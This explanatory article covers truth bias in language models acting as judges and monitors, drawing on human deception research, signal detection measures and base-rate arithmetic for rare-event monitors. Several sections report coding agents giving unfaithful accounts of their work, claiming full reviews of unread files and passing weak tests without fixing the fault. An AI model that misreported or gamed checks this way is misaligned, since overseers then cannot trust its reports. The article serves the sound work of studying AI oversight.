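# Truth bias in language models acting as judges and monitors

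## What is truth bias, and how is it measured?

Truth bias is the tendency to judge messages honest whether or not they are. Communication researchers have studied it in people since the 1980s. More recently, they and others have looked for it in language models, because developers now routinely use one model to check another's output. A model with a strong truth bias lets errors and false reports through when it does this checking.

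*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study of 8,600 coding sessions, includes a typical check as a worked example in its instructions for the judge model. A user gave a coding agent (a language model that edits files and runs commands on its own) the output of a failing test and asked it to fix the fault and run the test suite. The agent made two edits and reported, "All 256 tests pass, 8 integration tests deselected as expected." The judge, a second model, reads the record of the session and has to accept or reject that report. It should accept, because the record contains the test command and its output, with 256 tests passed and 8 deselected. If the record had contained no test run, the same report would have been unsupported, but a judge that read only the agent's closing message could not have told the difference.

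### Judges, monitors and oversight

A judge is a person or model that gives a verdict on a statement, an answer or a piece of work. A monitor is a judge that watches an AI system's actions or reasoning and flags what looks wrong or unsafe.

Model judges often grade answers to open-ended questions, which have no answer key. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual reason for using them, which is that new models appear every few weeks and human grading is slow. In that study, experts needed about 200 hours to grade five models' feedback on 366 faulty student programs. Judges also help produce training data and rewards, so the trained model can learn to repeat whatever the judge wrongly approved. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source models, describes an agent that wrote both practice tasks and the scripts to grade them. The scripts often exited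 with a success code without running any real tests, so the developers added a model judge to read each script and its execution trace. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) notes that organisations also use models to audit other models' work in code review, content moderation and compliance.

The reports that reach these judges are often wrong. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of 435 annotated reports from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. In the scenarios of *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file entirely unread in 67.9% of runs, and most of the reports on those runs either claimed a full review or did not mention the gap.

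Scalable oversight methods use a weaker judge to supervise a more capable AI system. The judge cannot redo the work, so it has to decide largely from what the stronger system shows it.

Consultancy is an oversight setting in which one AI argues for one answer before a judge, with no opponent. Experimenters may assign that AI the wrong answer to see how often the judge accepts it.

In debate, a second AI can argue against the first in front of the judge. Proponents hope the opponent will point out flaws the judge would miss alone.

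### The measures

Steven McCornack and Malcolm Parks introduced the term "truth bias" in 1986, according to Levine's *Deception and Deception Detection*, a summary of three decades of research on lying. Levine measures it as the number of messages judged honest divided by the total number judged. This fraction doesn't depend on whether the messages were actually honest, so researchers also report accuracy. Truth accuracy is the share of true messages judged true, lie accuracy is the share of lies judged to be lies, and overall accuracy is the share of all judgments that are correct.

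Suppose a judge considers 100 claims, half of them true, and accepts 45 of the true ones and 35 of the false ones.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| False claims | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| All claims | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Truth bias is 80%, truth accuracy 90% and lie accuracy 30%. Overall accuracy is 60%, because 45 acceptances and 15 rejections were right. Real models produce similar figures. *Reasoning Isn't Enough* (Barkett, Long and Thakur, 2025) tested language models on 200 hotel reviews, half of them deceptive, by asking whether each reviewer was lying. When the question was worded neutrally, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, had a truth bias of 79.5%, truth accuracy of 92%, lie accuracy of 33% and overall accuracy of 62.5%.

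Researchers who test model judges on answers or code use different words for the same cells of the table.

| Quantity | Deception research | Judges of work | Signal detection, with "accept" as yes | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good items accepted | Truth accuracy | True positive rate | Hit rate | 90% |
| Bad items rejected | Lie accuracy | True negative rate | 1 minus false-alarm rate | 30% |
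| All items accepted | Truth bias | Acceptance rate | Share of yes responses | 80% |

Jain and colleagues define "agreeableness" as a high true positive rate combined with a low true negative rate. Most of the 14 model judges they tested accepted more than 96% of valid feedback and rejected less than 25% of invalid feedback.

Error rates are easy to misread if it's unclear which verdict counts as positive. Chen and colleagues treat rejection as the positive response, so in their paper a "hit" is an error correctly rejected and a "false alarm" is sound work wrongly rejected. A reader who matched their false-alarm rate to the table above by name would put it in the wrong row.

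### Honest, true and correct

An "accept" verdict can mean that the speaker is honest, that the claim is true, or that the work is correct. In experiments on human lying, the first two usually coincide because researchers ask people to lie or tell the truth about things they know. With AI agents, no two of the three have to coincide.

*When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) describes a case in which an agent's report was true but its work was wrong. The task was to repair an output wrapper in Django, a web framework, so that its flush command would push out buffered text immediately. A Qwen model put the flush inside the write command and left the flush command itself ineffective. The official test writes some text, flushes, writes again, and then checks only whether any flush has occurred, so the patch passed. It also passed every additional official check in the study.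 The statement "the tests pass" was true, and nothing suggests that the agent was lying, but the flush command the user had asked for still did nothing. The patch also introduced a new error for outputs that accept writes but have no flush command.

A claim can also be false without any sign of a lie. In a session that Yang and colleagues describe, an agent added code to create missing database tables and said the tables would now exist. But its code discarded every database instruction because each one began with a comment. The agent learned this only when the user ran into the same errors again and complained. An agent can also complete a task successfully but give a false account of it, for instance by misdescribing what it checked.

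Bad work is equally poor evidence of dishonesty. *Truthgate* (2026) gave a small Qwen model coding tasks whose tests it could not honestly pass. In the 12 runs where the prompt did not forbid editing the tests, a label computed from the agent's actions alone marked nine as false claims of being done, even though the agent had disclosed in all nine reports that it had edited the contradictory test. *AgentSWE* (2026), which studies agents that build other agents, avoids this error by not counting a later failure on hidden tests, by itself, against what a builder reported about its own development tests.

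So we can't assume that a result about one of these questions holds for the others. Barkett and colleagues asked models whether a person was lying, whereas Jain and colleagues asked whether feedback was valid. A model could accept most statements in the first task and reject most feedback in the second. It could also label every author untrustworthy and still miss bugs. Strictly, truth bias concerns only judgments of honesty. Over-acceptance is broader. It means accepting more claims or work than the evidence, the base rate and the consequences of error justify, whether the faults are lies or honest mistakes. The base rate is the share of items under review that are false, wrong or harmful.

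### Discrimination and threshold

A judge may accept a false claim because it cannot tell false claims from true ones, or because it requires a lot of contrary evidence before rejecting any claim, even if it can tell them apart fairly well. Psychologists separate these two causes with signal detection theory, which was first developed for tasks such as hearing a faint tone. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) sets out the standard version. Applied to claims, the theory assumes that each one looks credible to the judge to some degree. True claims look more credible on average, but some false claims look more credible than some true ones. The judge accepts every claim whose apparent credibility is above a threshold, called the criterion.

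Discrimination is the distance between the two groups, and the threshold is the position of the line. If H is the share of true claims accepted and F the share of false claims accepted, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the mean of a normal curve, in standard deviations, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A d′ ("d-prime") of 0 means that the judge cannot tell true statements from false ones. A c of 0 means that the judge's criterion is neutral, halfway between the two groups, and a negative c means that the judge leans towards accepting statements.

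In the example above, H is 0.90 and F is 0.70. Their z values are about 1.28 and 0.52, so d′ is about 0.76 and c is about −0.90. The judge has some ability to discriminate and a strong tendency to accept. If d′ stays the same and the line moves to the neutral point, each group's average lies 0.38 standard deviations from the line, and the judge accepts about 65% of true claims and 35% of false ones. It now catches 65% of false claims instead of 30%, but accepts 65% of true claims instead of 90%, so overall accuracy rises only from 60% to 65%. On an evenly split set, no other position of the line would give this judge higher accuracy, so any further gain has to come from better discrimination.

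Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, found a shift of this kind towards leniency. They gave 14 models an image, a question and a proposed answer, and varied only whether a plausible explanation came with the answer. Explanations lowered the average rejection rate for wrong answers by 12.5 to 13.8 percentage points, depending on the type of explanation. Overall accuracy fell by less than 2 points because the models also accepted more of the correct answers, which nearly offset the added errors. Average c moved towards acceptance by 0.39 to 0.45, and average d′ showed no clear change.

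Judges can also become more inclined to reject what they are shown. Chen and colleagues asked five models to audit restaurant recommendations, along with accounts of varying length of how an assistant had reached them. The models could always see the evidence against each planted error, and they caught nearly all the errors whatever the account. But as the accounts grew more detailed, the share of correct recommendations that the most susceptible model wrongly rejected rose from 58% to 96%, so a warning about gullibility would have been wrong for that model on this task.

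Stanislaw and Todorov point out that d′ is independent of the threshold only if both groups follow normal curves of equal spread, and that accept-or-reject verdicts alone cannot test this. The calculation also fails when a judge accepts all or none of a group, because z is then infinite, so researchers usually apply a small correction to the counts. A good fit does not show that a model works by comparing an inner impression with a threshold. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026), which applies the theory to models' own answers to factual questions, uses the theory to divide up performance, not to explain how models think.

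### When a high acceptance rate is an error

If 95 of 100 reports are accurate, a perfect judge accepts those 95 and has a "truth bias" of 95%. Barkett and colleagues count any rate above 50% as truth bias, which is reasonable for their set because exactly half of the reviews were deceptive. When the split is uneven, the same cut-off can mislead in either direction. If only 10 of 100 items are sound, a judge that accepts 40 has passed at least 30 bad ones, but its 40% rate counts as lie bias, the tendency to judge messages deceptive whether or not they are. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) points out that a judge that marks every answer correct produces a score of 100% whatever the true figure is.

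Calling a judge over-accepting therefore requires an independent check of which items were sound, and separate error rates for sound and unsound items. It also requires a definition of "unsound", which can greatly change the base rate. Yang and colleagues found at least one unfaithful claim in 37.24% of the SWE-chat reports they annotated. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, which draws on the same collection, found severe overselling of success in 1.8% of sessions. The two figures are compatible because the first counts reports with any unsupported claim, while the second counts only sessions with flagrant or consequential cases. But a monitor that accepts 90% of items would seem far too lenient by the first standard and, judging by its acceptance rate alone, somewhat too strict by the second.

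The evidence available to the judge also matters. A judge that sees only a final message may be unable to tell when it is false, and then it needs access to the record or the code. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) gives its code judge a sandbox where it can write and run its own tests. Even then, the judge can prove a program wrong by finding one valid input that breaks it, but failing to find one does not prove the program is correct.

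The best threshold also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. In the worked example, moving from the lenient threshold to a neutral one rejects about 17 more false claims, but also about 13 more true ones. The move is worthwhile if accepting a false claim does more than roughly three-quarters as much harm as rejecting a true one. That condition is easily met for a monitor guarding against the deletion of a company's database. It may not be met for a judge if each rejection makes an engineer repeat a day of sound work and only a trivial slip is at stake. In that case, the lenient judge, which accepts 80% of claims, would be the better one to use.

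## What does research on people show about believing others?

People believe most of what others tell them, and they are usually right to, because most of what people say is honest. In experiments where half the messages are lies, people still judge more than half of the messages to be honest, and they distinguish lies from truths only slightly better than chance.

Recent research offers two competing explanations for this. Timothy Levine, a communication researcher, argues that people believe by default until something makes them suspicious. Chris Street, a psychologist, argues that people with little evidence make an informed guess, and that they guess "lie" when the circumstances suggest lying. Levine's account implies that a credulous judge needs something to trigger doubt, while Street's implies that the judge needs better information about how often speakers lie in that setting, or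 permission not to guess.

### Truth-default theory

Levine's theory grew out of an experiment that he and McCornack published in 1990, in which they made some participants suspicious of the people they were judging. Even the highly suspicious group leaned towards believing. Levine recounts in *Truth Default Theory (TDT)* that he first blamed this tendency on flawed or lazy thinking, but later came to see it as useful and usually accurate.

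The truth default is a state of mind in which a listener takes a message as honest without considering that it might be a lie. It differs from truth bias, since a judge who weighs every statement carefully and accepts 80% of them shows truth bias but is not in the default state.

Suppose a man tells a colleague that a late train made him miss a meeting. She takes this as true and thinks no more about it. On Levine's theory, she will go on believing him unless a trigger makes her consider a lie. He lists five kinds of trigger, without claiming that the list is complete:

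- the speaker has an apparent motive to lie
- the speaker's manner seems dishonest
- the story contradicts itself
- the story conflicts with something the listener knows
- a third party warns the listener

If another colleague mentions seeing the man in a café at the time, that may cross a first threshold, at which she becomes suspicious, suspends her belief and starts looking for evidence. She calls him a liar only if the evidence crosses a second, higher threshold, for instance if the railway's records show that the train ran on time. If she finds nothing decisive, she may stay suspicious for a while, but she will probably go back to believing him. All this can happen long after the original conversation.

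The signal detection model in the previous section has one threshold, for the verdict. Levine adds a threshold for suspicion, so a listener may miss a lie she could have recognised because nothing prompted her to check for one.

David Clare tested whether people consider honesty without being prompted. He showed participants true and false statements, some plausible and some not, and asked some of them to list their thoughts before anyone had mentioned lying. Fewer than 5% of these participants mentioned honesty or deception. Levine (2021), in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, notes that research assistants in psychology laboratories often pose as participants. Real participants almost never suspect this, so their accuracy at detecting the lie is close to zero. Neither observation rules out a brief doubt that people don't report, and in both settings people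 had little reason to expect a lie. But both suggest that people believe others more readily in ordinary life than in experiments that ask them whether someone is lying, because the question itself triggers suspicion.

Evidence on motives also fits the theory. In three experiments, Levine and colleagues found that people believed nearly all confessions but often doubted denials. A guilty person has an obvious reason to deny an offence, while an innocent person has no obvious reason to confess.

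Levine gives two reasons why believing others by default serves people well. The first, from *When to believe lies*, is that if nobody presumed honesty, people would have to check every statement, which would be an unthinkable burden. The second is that the presumption is usually correct. Kim Serota and colleagues asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about the lies they had told in the past 24 hours. The most common answer was none, and a few prolific liars told most of the lies. Researchers have since found the same pattern in Britain, the Netherlands and elsewhere. A 2024 paper listed in Levine's *What's New with Tim (Jan. 2025)* found it across seven studies from five continents. *Harnessing the benefits of honesty* (Le and Chopik, 2025) also concludes that people are generally honest, and that most dishonesty is fairly benign or well meant.

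The surveys rely on people's own accounts of their lying, so they may miss some of it. The lopsided pattern also limits the argument, because believing everyone works well for a listener who deals with many ordinary people but badly for one who deals repeatedly with a prolific liar. Levine accepts this and recommends trust where honesty is common and being fooled does little harm, and suspicion where lies are frequent or damaging.

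### How well people detect lies

The standard summary of the experiments is Bond and DePaulo's *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), a meta-analysis that pools results from 206 documents dating from 1941 to 2005. In total, 24,483 judges assessed messages from 4,435 speakers. In a typical study, about 40 people each judged 16 messages lasting just under a minute. The judges were mostly students and did not know the speakers. Bond and DePaulo left out studies that trained the judges, told them what to look for or gave them aids such as a polygraph.

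On average, judges were right 54% of the time. They correctly classified 61% of truths and 47% of lies, a difference researchers call the veracity effect. They judged about 57% of all messages honest. Results varied little from study to study. No sample of judges averaged more than 73% correct, and fewer than one in seven averaged above 60%.

In signal detection terms, people discriminate poorly and lean only mildly towards belief. Bond and DePaulo report an average d′ of 0.24. Putting their average accuracies into the formula for the threshold gives a c of about −0.17, compared with −0.90 for the lenient judge in the previous section's example. They also calculate that a judge with this d′ and no leaning would be right 54.8% of the time. The actual average in the same studies was 54.5%, so removing truth bias would have raised these judges' overall accuracy by only about 0.3 percentage points.

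In studies where judges caught more lies, they also tended to misjudge more truths, with a correlation of −0.53 between the two accuracies. Bond and DePaulo attribute this mostly to differences in threshold, with some groups of judges more suspicious than others. The share of messages that judges called honest was unrelated to their overall accuracy.

These figures come from an artificial setting. In 343 of the 384 samples of judges, exactly half of the messages were lies, which is far more than most people meet in daily life. This split affects the results because judges who are better on truths than on lies score higher as the share of truths rises, a relation that Hee Sun Park and Levine expressed as a formula. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025), in the journal *Communication Research*, re-analyses Bond and DePaulo's data using truth-default theory and discusses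 the implications of the even split.

The judges also had little useful evidence. Bond and DePaulo compared studies by what the judges could see and hear.

| Judges received | Messages judged honest | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Video without sound | 52.2% | 50.5% |
| Sound only | 58.8% | 53.0% |
| Video with sound | 56.3% | 54.0% |

Judges who could see but not hear the speaker were barely better than chance at telling lies from truths. Experiments that directly compared media confirmed this, and people distinguished the two better even from a written transcript than from silent video. Their limited skill seems to come mostly from the words and the voice.

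Bond and DePaulo explain the general reluctance to call people liars by a double standard. People see their own lies as small, practical and easily excused, but they treat other people's lies as a grave moral failing and imagine liars as anxious and guilt-stricken. On this view, calling someone a liar is a serious accusation, which people reserve for speakers who look anxious or guilty. Anyone with a lot at stake should therefore look less honest, even when telling the truth. Judges called 57% of messages honest in studies where speakers had no special motive to be believed and 53% in studies where they had one, though overall accuracy was about the same. The drop was clear when judges could see the speaker and disappeared when they could only hear the voice, as one would expect if people's idea of a liar is based more on appearance than on voice. Appearance is not the whole explanation,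 however, because experiments that varied motivation directly found that motivated lies were slightly easier to catch.

The cues that lead people to judge someone a liar largely match the cues that separate liars from truth-tellers. Hartwig and Bond reported this in *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011), a set of four meta-analyses testing the popular explanation that people detect lies poorly because they look for the wrong signs. In two of the analyses, the correlations between the two sets of cues were 0.59 and 0.72. People around the world say that liars avoid eye contact, which is a poor guide to lying, but across 153 samples eye contact correlated only weakly with judgments of lying (−0.15). Judges were much more likely to suspect speakers who seemed incompetent (0.59) or ambivalent (0.49).

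Hartwig and Bond conclude that cues to lying are weak, because liars and truth-tellers behave much alike, and that people rarely rely on the wrong cues. Teaching judges a better list of cues should therefore help less than finding ways to make liars and truth-tellers differ more.

### The adaptive lie detector

Street (2015) builds his Adaptive Lie Detector account (*ALIED*) on the point that a judge with weak evidence has to rely on something else.

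Street distinguishes two kinds of information. Individuating information is about the particular statement, such as how detailed it is or whether the speaker later confessed that it was false. Context-general information is about statements of that sort, such as "people rarely lie about this" or "salespeople often lie to me". On his account, people prefer individuating information when it is good and rely more on context as it gets weaker. People usually tell the truth in daily life, so context usually favours belief, which produces truth bias. Where context favours disbelief, the same process produces lie bias. Street cites research in which police officers said they expected most people to lie to them, and other research in which officers showed a lie bias.

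He also questions how far Levine's theory can be tested. Because the list of triggers is open-ended, a researcher can decide after the fact that whatever led to a verdict of lying was a trigger. Street's account makes a more specific prediction, that the effect of context should shrink steadily as the evidence about a statement improves.

Street, Bischof and colleagues (2015), in *Inferring Others' Hidden Thoughts*, tested that prediction with 80 participants. They invented a trivia game and told participants that its players had a chance to cheat and all later denied cheating. Participants first learned how well four cues, such as a higher-pitched voice, predicted honesty. Players who showed a given cue told the truth between 20% and 80% of the time, depending on the cue. The researchers then told half the participants that the game was easy, so most players had no need to cheat, and the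 other half that it was hard, so most players must have cheated and lied about it. Finally, participants judged new players from one cue each, without feedback.

When players who showed the cue lied exactly half the time, the cue was useless, and the direction of participants' bias depended on context. Participants who thought the game was easy judged 67% of these players honest, while those who thought it was hard judged 41% honest. The difference between the groups shrank as the cues became more informative, whether they pointed to honesty or to lying.

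The experiment shows that people can lean towards belief or disbelief, and that they lean most when they know least. It does not test whether people believe by default when nobody asks them to judge, because participants knew throughout that their task was to spot liars. When asked what share of players had cheated, the "hard game" group estimated 58.5%, which implies 41.5% honest players and closely matches its 41% rate of belief. The "easy game" group estimated 44.5%, which implies 55.5% honest players, yet it believed 67% of the players who showed a useless cue, a result that fits Street's account less neatly. The gap could reflect a leftover tendency to believe, or just a habit of choosing the likelier answer, though such a habit should also have pushed the "hard game" group further towards disbelief.

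Evidence from outside the laboratory game also fits Street's account. Helm's *Adaptive Lie Detection and Perceived Prevalence of False Reports* found that people's beliefs about the prevalence of false reports influenced how they evaluated reports of sexual offences.

In their joint paper *Lie–truth judgments*, Levine and Street (2024) compare the two accounts. Under both, truth bias is sensible in a mostly honest world, and good evidence should override it. Several kinds of result could still distinguish between them.

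Levine and Street disagree about whether disbelief takes more effort than belief. Levine writes that "the human unconscious is a believer" and that doubt takes cognitive effort. If so, distracting or hurrying people should make them more trusting. Street argues that the easier judgment is whichever one fits the context, so distracted people who expect lies should still disbelieve. He cites an experiment in which suspicious participants made 7.4% more lie judgments when distracted than when not, a difference that was not statistically significant. He also cites studies in which people disbelieved as quickly as they believed. This evidence favours his account, at least for people who already know that they are judging honesty.

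Another test is whether people ever show a lie bias, which Street predicts wherever they expect most speakers to lie and have weak evidence about each statement. Under a lie bias, accuracy should rise as lies become more common, the reverse of the usual pattern. Levine says he has never seen a lie bias in his own data, even among highly suspicious participants. The trivia experiment produced one, but it used written descriptions of imaginary players. Levine's participants judged real speakers, whose manner and words may have given participants other reasons to believe them.

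In work that Street describes, people who could answer "unsure" showed less truth bias than people who had to choose between "lie" and "truth". This suggests some "truth" answers are guesses. Street concludes that judges who need reliable accuracy should abstain when they lack good evidence, even though "truth" is usually the better guess.

The hardest setting to arrange for comparing the theories is one where lies are common but nobody has raised the question of honesty. Levine's theory implies that people would go on believing others, while Street's implies that they would lean towards disbelief once they had learned how common lies were. But learning this could itself count as a trigger under Levine's theory, so a lean towards disbelief might not decide between the two unless proponents of Levine's theory had specified beforehand what counts as a trigger.

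### What suspicion and questioning do

In their 1990 experiment, Levine and McCornack found that warning people they might hear lies reduced truth bias but did not remove it. In later work, Levine and colleagues examined truths and lies separately. Suspicious judges caught more lies but also disbelieved more honest speakers, so their overall accuracy stayed about the same. This is what one would expect if suspicion makes people more willing to call a statement a lie without changing how well they can tell lies from truths.

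Mariëlle Stel and colleagues reported a more damaging effect in 2020, with distrust leading people to rate truth-tellers as more deceitful than liars. Participants judged videos of both while either squinting, to induce distrust, or rounding their eyes, to induce trust. Distrustful participants rated the truth-tellers as more deceitful by 0.89 standard deviations in one study and 2.09 in another, while trusting participants rated the liars as more deceitful by 1.07. Stel and colleagues attributed part of the effect to distrustful participants relying more on false beliefs about how liars behave.

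Levine agreed that distrust makes people worse at recognising honest speakers, but he doubted both the reversal and the explanation. Across studies, people tell lies from truth slightly better than chance, by about 0.4 standard deviations. Cues such as gaze and posture are mostly unrelated to lying, so relying on them should lower accuracy towards chance, not far below it. He suggested that results like these depend on which speakers a study uses. Some liars seem sincere and some honest people seem shifty, and a small sample may contain too many of either.

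Stel and van Dijk (2021), in *Response*, replied that distrust differs from suspicion. A suspicious person is uncertain about someone's motives, while a distrustful person expects bad ones. All their participants were already moderately suspicious because they knew they would be rating truthfulness, so the experiment added distrust to that suspicion. They also pointed out that earlier studies of suspicion had mixed results, and that one of the cues, more hand movement, does predict the opposite of what participants assumed. About 28% of participants mentioned that cue.

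Levine's argument about the mechanism is stronger. One misleading cue, mentioned by about a quarter of participants, is unlikely to produce a gap of two standard deviations, and Stel and van Dijk themselves say that false beliefs explain only part of the effect. An experiment with many more speakers would show whether the reversal is real. Neither side's evidence suggests that general distrust makes people better at telling lies from truths.

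People see a speaker who has answered follow-up questions as more honest, whether or not the speaker is lying. Researchers call this the probing effect. It may occur because asking a question feels like checking, so a liar who answers smoothly seems to have passed a test, even if the answer contains nothing verifiable. Bond and DePaulo also found that people tend to regard those they are talking with as honest. Levine warns that badly chosen questions can push accuracy below chance.

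### What raises accuracy

Outside the laboratory, people seldom catch a lie by watching the speaker. In 2002 Park, Levine and colleagues asked people how they had discovered lies in their own lives. Most said they had learned of the lie through a confession or outside evidence, often hours, weeks or months later. Sanchez lists four later studies that also found that such information matters more than the speaker's behaviour. These studies cover only lies that people eventually discovered, so they don't show how often people detect lies.

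Laboratory judges also do better when they have something to check a statement against. J. Pete Blair, Levine and a colleague ran ten experiments in which some judges received background information, such as where a crime happened and what the thief took. These judges were substantially more accurate than those who had only the statement. But Street notes that the information helped only when the researchers encouraged people to attend to it. In *Putting the detective work in lie detection*, Anderson (2015) concludes that the evidence favours "what is said rather than how it is said", and quotes Levine's advice to do a little detective work.

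Levine distinguishes checking a story for coherence (whether it agrees with itself) from checking it for correspondence (whether it agrees with known facts). He considers correspondence generally more useful. A careful liar can keep a story consistent, but has much less control over receipts, records and other witnesses.

Questions help when they produce answers that a judge can check against evidence. An investigator who asks a suspect "are you telling the truth?" learns little from a confident yes, but asking which route the suspect took home yields a claim that camera footage can confirm or refute. In one study by Levine and colleagues, experts who could freely question people suspected of cheating were more than 90% accurate. Levine attributes this to skill in drawing out useful information rather than a talent for reading behaviour. That skill depends heavily on knowing the situation,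 so the same experts may not do as well in an unfamiliar setting.

Judges can also become less accurate when they see weaker evidence alongside good evidence. In a 2013 experiment that Street describes, Bond, Howard and colleagues told judges each speaker's incentives, which perfectly predicted whether the speaker was lying. Judges with only this information were almost always right. When they could also observe the speaker's behaviour, they gave it some weight, and their accuracy fell to just under 80%.

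## How do base rates change what a judge's accuracy means?

A judge's accuracy can rise from half to nearly two-thirds just because the share of honest messages changes, even if the judge gets no better at telling lies from truths. An accuracy figure therefore means little unless the mix of items is known. The problem is worst for monitors that look for rare events, because a monitor can do well in a test and still raise mostly false alarms in use.

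### The Park-Levine model

Park and Levine published their formula for this effect in 2001. Suppose that a share p of the messages is honest, and that the judge is right about a share T of the honest messages (its truth accuracy) and a share L of the lies (its lie accuracy). Correctly judged truths then make up pT of the whole set, and correctly judged lies make up (1 − p)L. Overall accuracy is the sum of the two:

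A = pT + (1 − p)L

This is the same as A = L + p(T − L), so accuracy moves in a straight line from L to T as the share of honest messages goes from none to all. It rises if the judge does better on truths and falls if the judge does better on lies.

Levine and colleagues tested the formula in 2006 and reported that accuracy changed predictably and linearly with the share of honest messages. A judge who judges 67% of truths and 34% of lies correctly is about 51% accurate when half the messages are honest and about 64% accurate when nine in ten are. This judge can barely tell truths from lies, since it believes 67% of the truths and 66% of the lies. A judge that believed every message would do better on the mostly honest set, with 90% accuracy.

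The line slopes the other way for a judge with a lie bias. Markowitz and Levine (2025), in *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, had gemini-1.5-flash, a small Google model, judge whether people were lying. Higley (2025), in *Can AI tell when someone's lying?*, reports that in one of the 12 studies the model correctly identified 85.8% of lies but only 19.5% of truths. The table applies the formula to both sets of rates.

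| Share of messages that are honest | Example judge | Gemini model | Judge that believes everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 37% | 79% | 10% |
| 50% | 51% | 53% | 50% |
| 90% | 64% | 26% | 90% |

The example judge and the model look about equally poor on an even split, but the model does far worse on a mostly honest set. Markowitz and Levine found a similar drop when they used a more lifelike mix of honest and lying speakers. The model they tested was right 15.9% of the time on interviews that people judge with over 70% accuracy.

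### Does the formula hold in conversation?

Levine, Clare and colleagues (2014), in *The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy*, ran three experiments, with 120, 205 and 243 participants, in which some judges took part in the conversation and others only watched. In all three, accuracy rose linearly with the share of honest messages (average r = .61). The pattern held for both kinds of judge, and for strangers and acquaintances. Park and Levine (2017), in *The effects of truth-lie base-rates on deception detection accuracy in Korea*, found the same pattern when Korean students judged videos of American students who denied cheating.

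Interpersonal deception theory, which Judee Burgoon helped develop, holds that people do pick up on whether someone is lying to them, and that live interaction changes how well they do so. In *Rejoinder to Levine, Clare et al.'s Comparison of the Park-Levine Probability Model*, Burgoon (2015) objected that the Park-Levine formula describes accuracy without explaining it, that the experiments rested on a faulty idea of interactive deception, and that her theory could also explain the results. She added that people's judgments vary with how deceptive a message is as the conversation goes on. In *Base Rates, Deception Detection, and Deception Theory*, Park and Levine (2015) used Burgoon's own interactive data to argue that people are insensitive to whether others are lying, in conversation as elsewhere.

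Burgoon is right that the formula is only a description. If researchers measure T, L and A on the same messages, the formula holds by arithmetic, so no experiment could refute it. The assumption that T and L stay the same when the mix changes could be false, but the experiments support it.

But a straight line doesn't show that people are insensitive to lies. Judges who caught 80% of lies and recognised 90% of truths would also produce one if those rates held steady. Better evidence for Park and Levine's view is that truth accuracy and lie accuracy add up to little more than 100%, the total for a judge who can't tell lies from truths at all. The sum was 108% in Bond and DePaulo's meta-analysis.

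T and L may also shift when judges are told what mix of truths and lies to expect. Street and Richardson (2014), in *Lies, Damn Lies, and Expectations*, told participants that 20%, 50% or 80% of speakers would be truthful. This affected judgments early in each statement, but every group then developed a truth bias. In their final verdicts, participants who expected mostly truths had a truth bias, but those who expected mostly lies had no lie bias. So people adjust to a stated base rate, but not fully, and forecasts based on T and L from uninformed judges may be somewhat wrong for informed ones.

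### Rare events

Suppose an AI agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. A monitor catches 8 of the 10 and wrongly flags 2% of the 9,990 harmless actions.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless actions | 200 | 9,790 | 9,990 |
| All actions | 208 | 9,792 | 10,000 |

Only 8 of the 208 flags are right, or about 4%. Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause once we have seen its effect, produces the same answer:

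P(harmful given a flag) = (0.001 × 0.80) / (0.001 × 0.80 + 0.999 × 0.02) ≈ 0.04

It's often easier to work in odds. Before the monitor gives its verdict, the odds that an action is harmful are 1 to 999. The monitor flags 80% of harmful actions and 2% of harmless ones, so a flag is 40 times as likely if the action is harmful. Multiplying the initial odds by 40 gives the odds that a flagged action is harmful, which are 40 to 999, or about 1 to 25. A flag is strong evidence of harm, but harm was so unlikely to begin with that it remains unlikely.

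Overall accuracy is not a useful measure here. The monitor classifies 98% of actions correctly, but a monitor that never flagged anything would classify 99.9% correctly.

The same problem led a committee of the US National Academies to advise against relying on polygraph (lie detector) tests to screen government employees. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (Fienberg, 2002) presents the committee's example of an agency with 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies. If the agency makes the test sensitive enough to catch eight spies, about 1,600 people fail, almost all of them innocent. If it adjusts the test so that only about 40 innocent people fail, it catches only two spies. The committee considered both results unacceptable.

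Computer security has an even lower base rate. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagines a small network that logs a million records a day, about 20 of which come from real intrusions. If a detector catches every intrusion and wrongly flags one in 100,000 harmless records, about two-thirds of its alarms are real. That share falls to about 2% if it wrongly flags one in 1,000.

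Axelsson also considers how false alarms affect the people who respond to them. Studies of operators in settings such as power stations and paper mills suggest that most lose faith in an alarm by the time half its warnings are false. Axelsson found no such experiments in computer security, so the exact threshold there is a guess. A monitor's catch rate no longer matters if the reviewer stops reading its flags.

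False alarms also add up over a long session. If a session contains 100 harmless actions and the monitor has a 2% chance of wrongly flagging each one, independently of the others, about 87% of harmless sessions will contain at least one flag. Real errors tend to cluster, which would lower that figure, but the false-alarm rate per session can still be much higher than the rate per action.

### When accepting by default is right

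A monitor can be worth using even if 96% of its flags are wrong, because missing a harmful action may be far worse than checking a harmless one.

Let q be the probability that an action is harmful, given all the evidence. Let M be the cost of missing a harmful action and C the cost of a false alarm. Flagging the action has an expected cost of (1 − q)C, because the flag is wasted if the action is harmless. Accepting it has an expected cost of qM. Flagging is cheaper when qM is greater than (1 − q)C, which means when

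q > C / (C + M)

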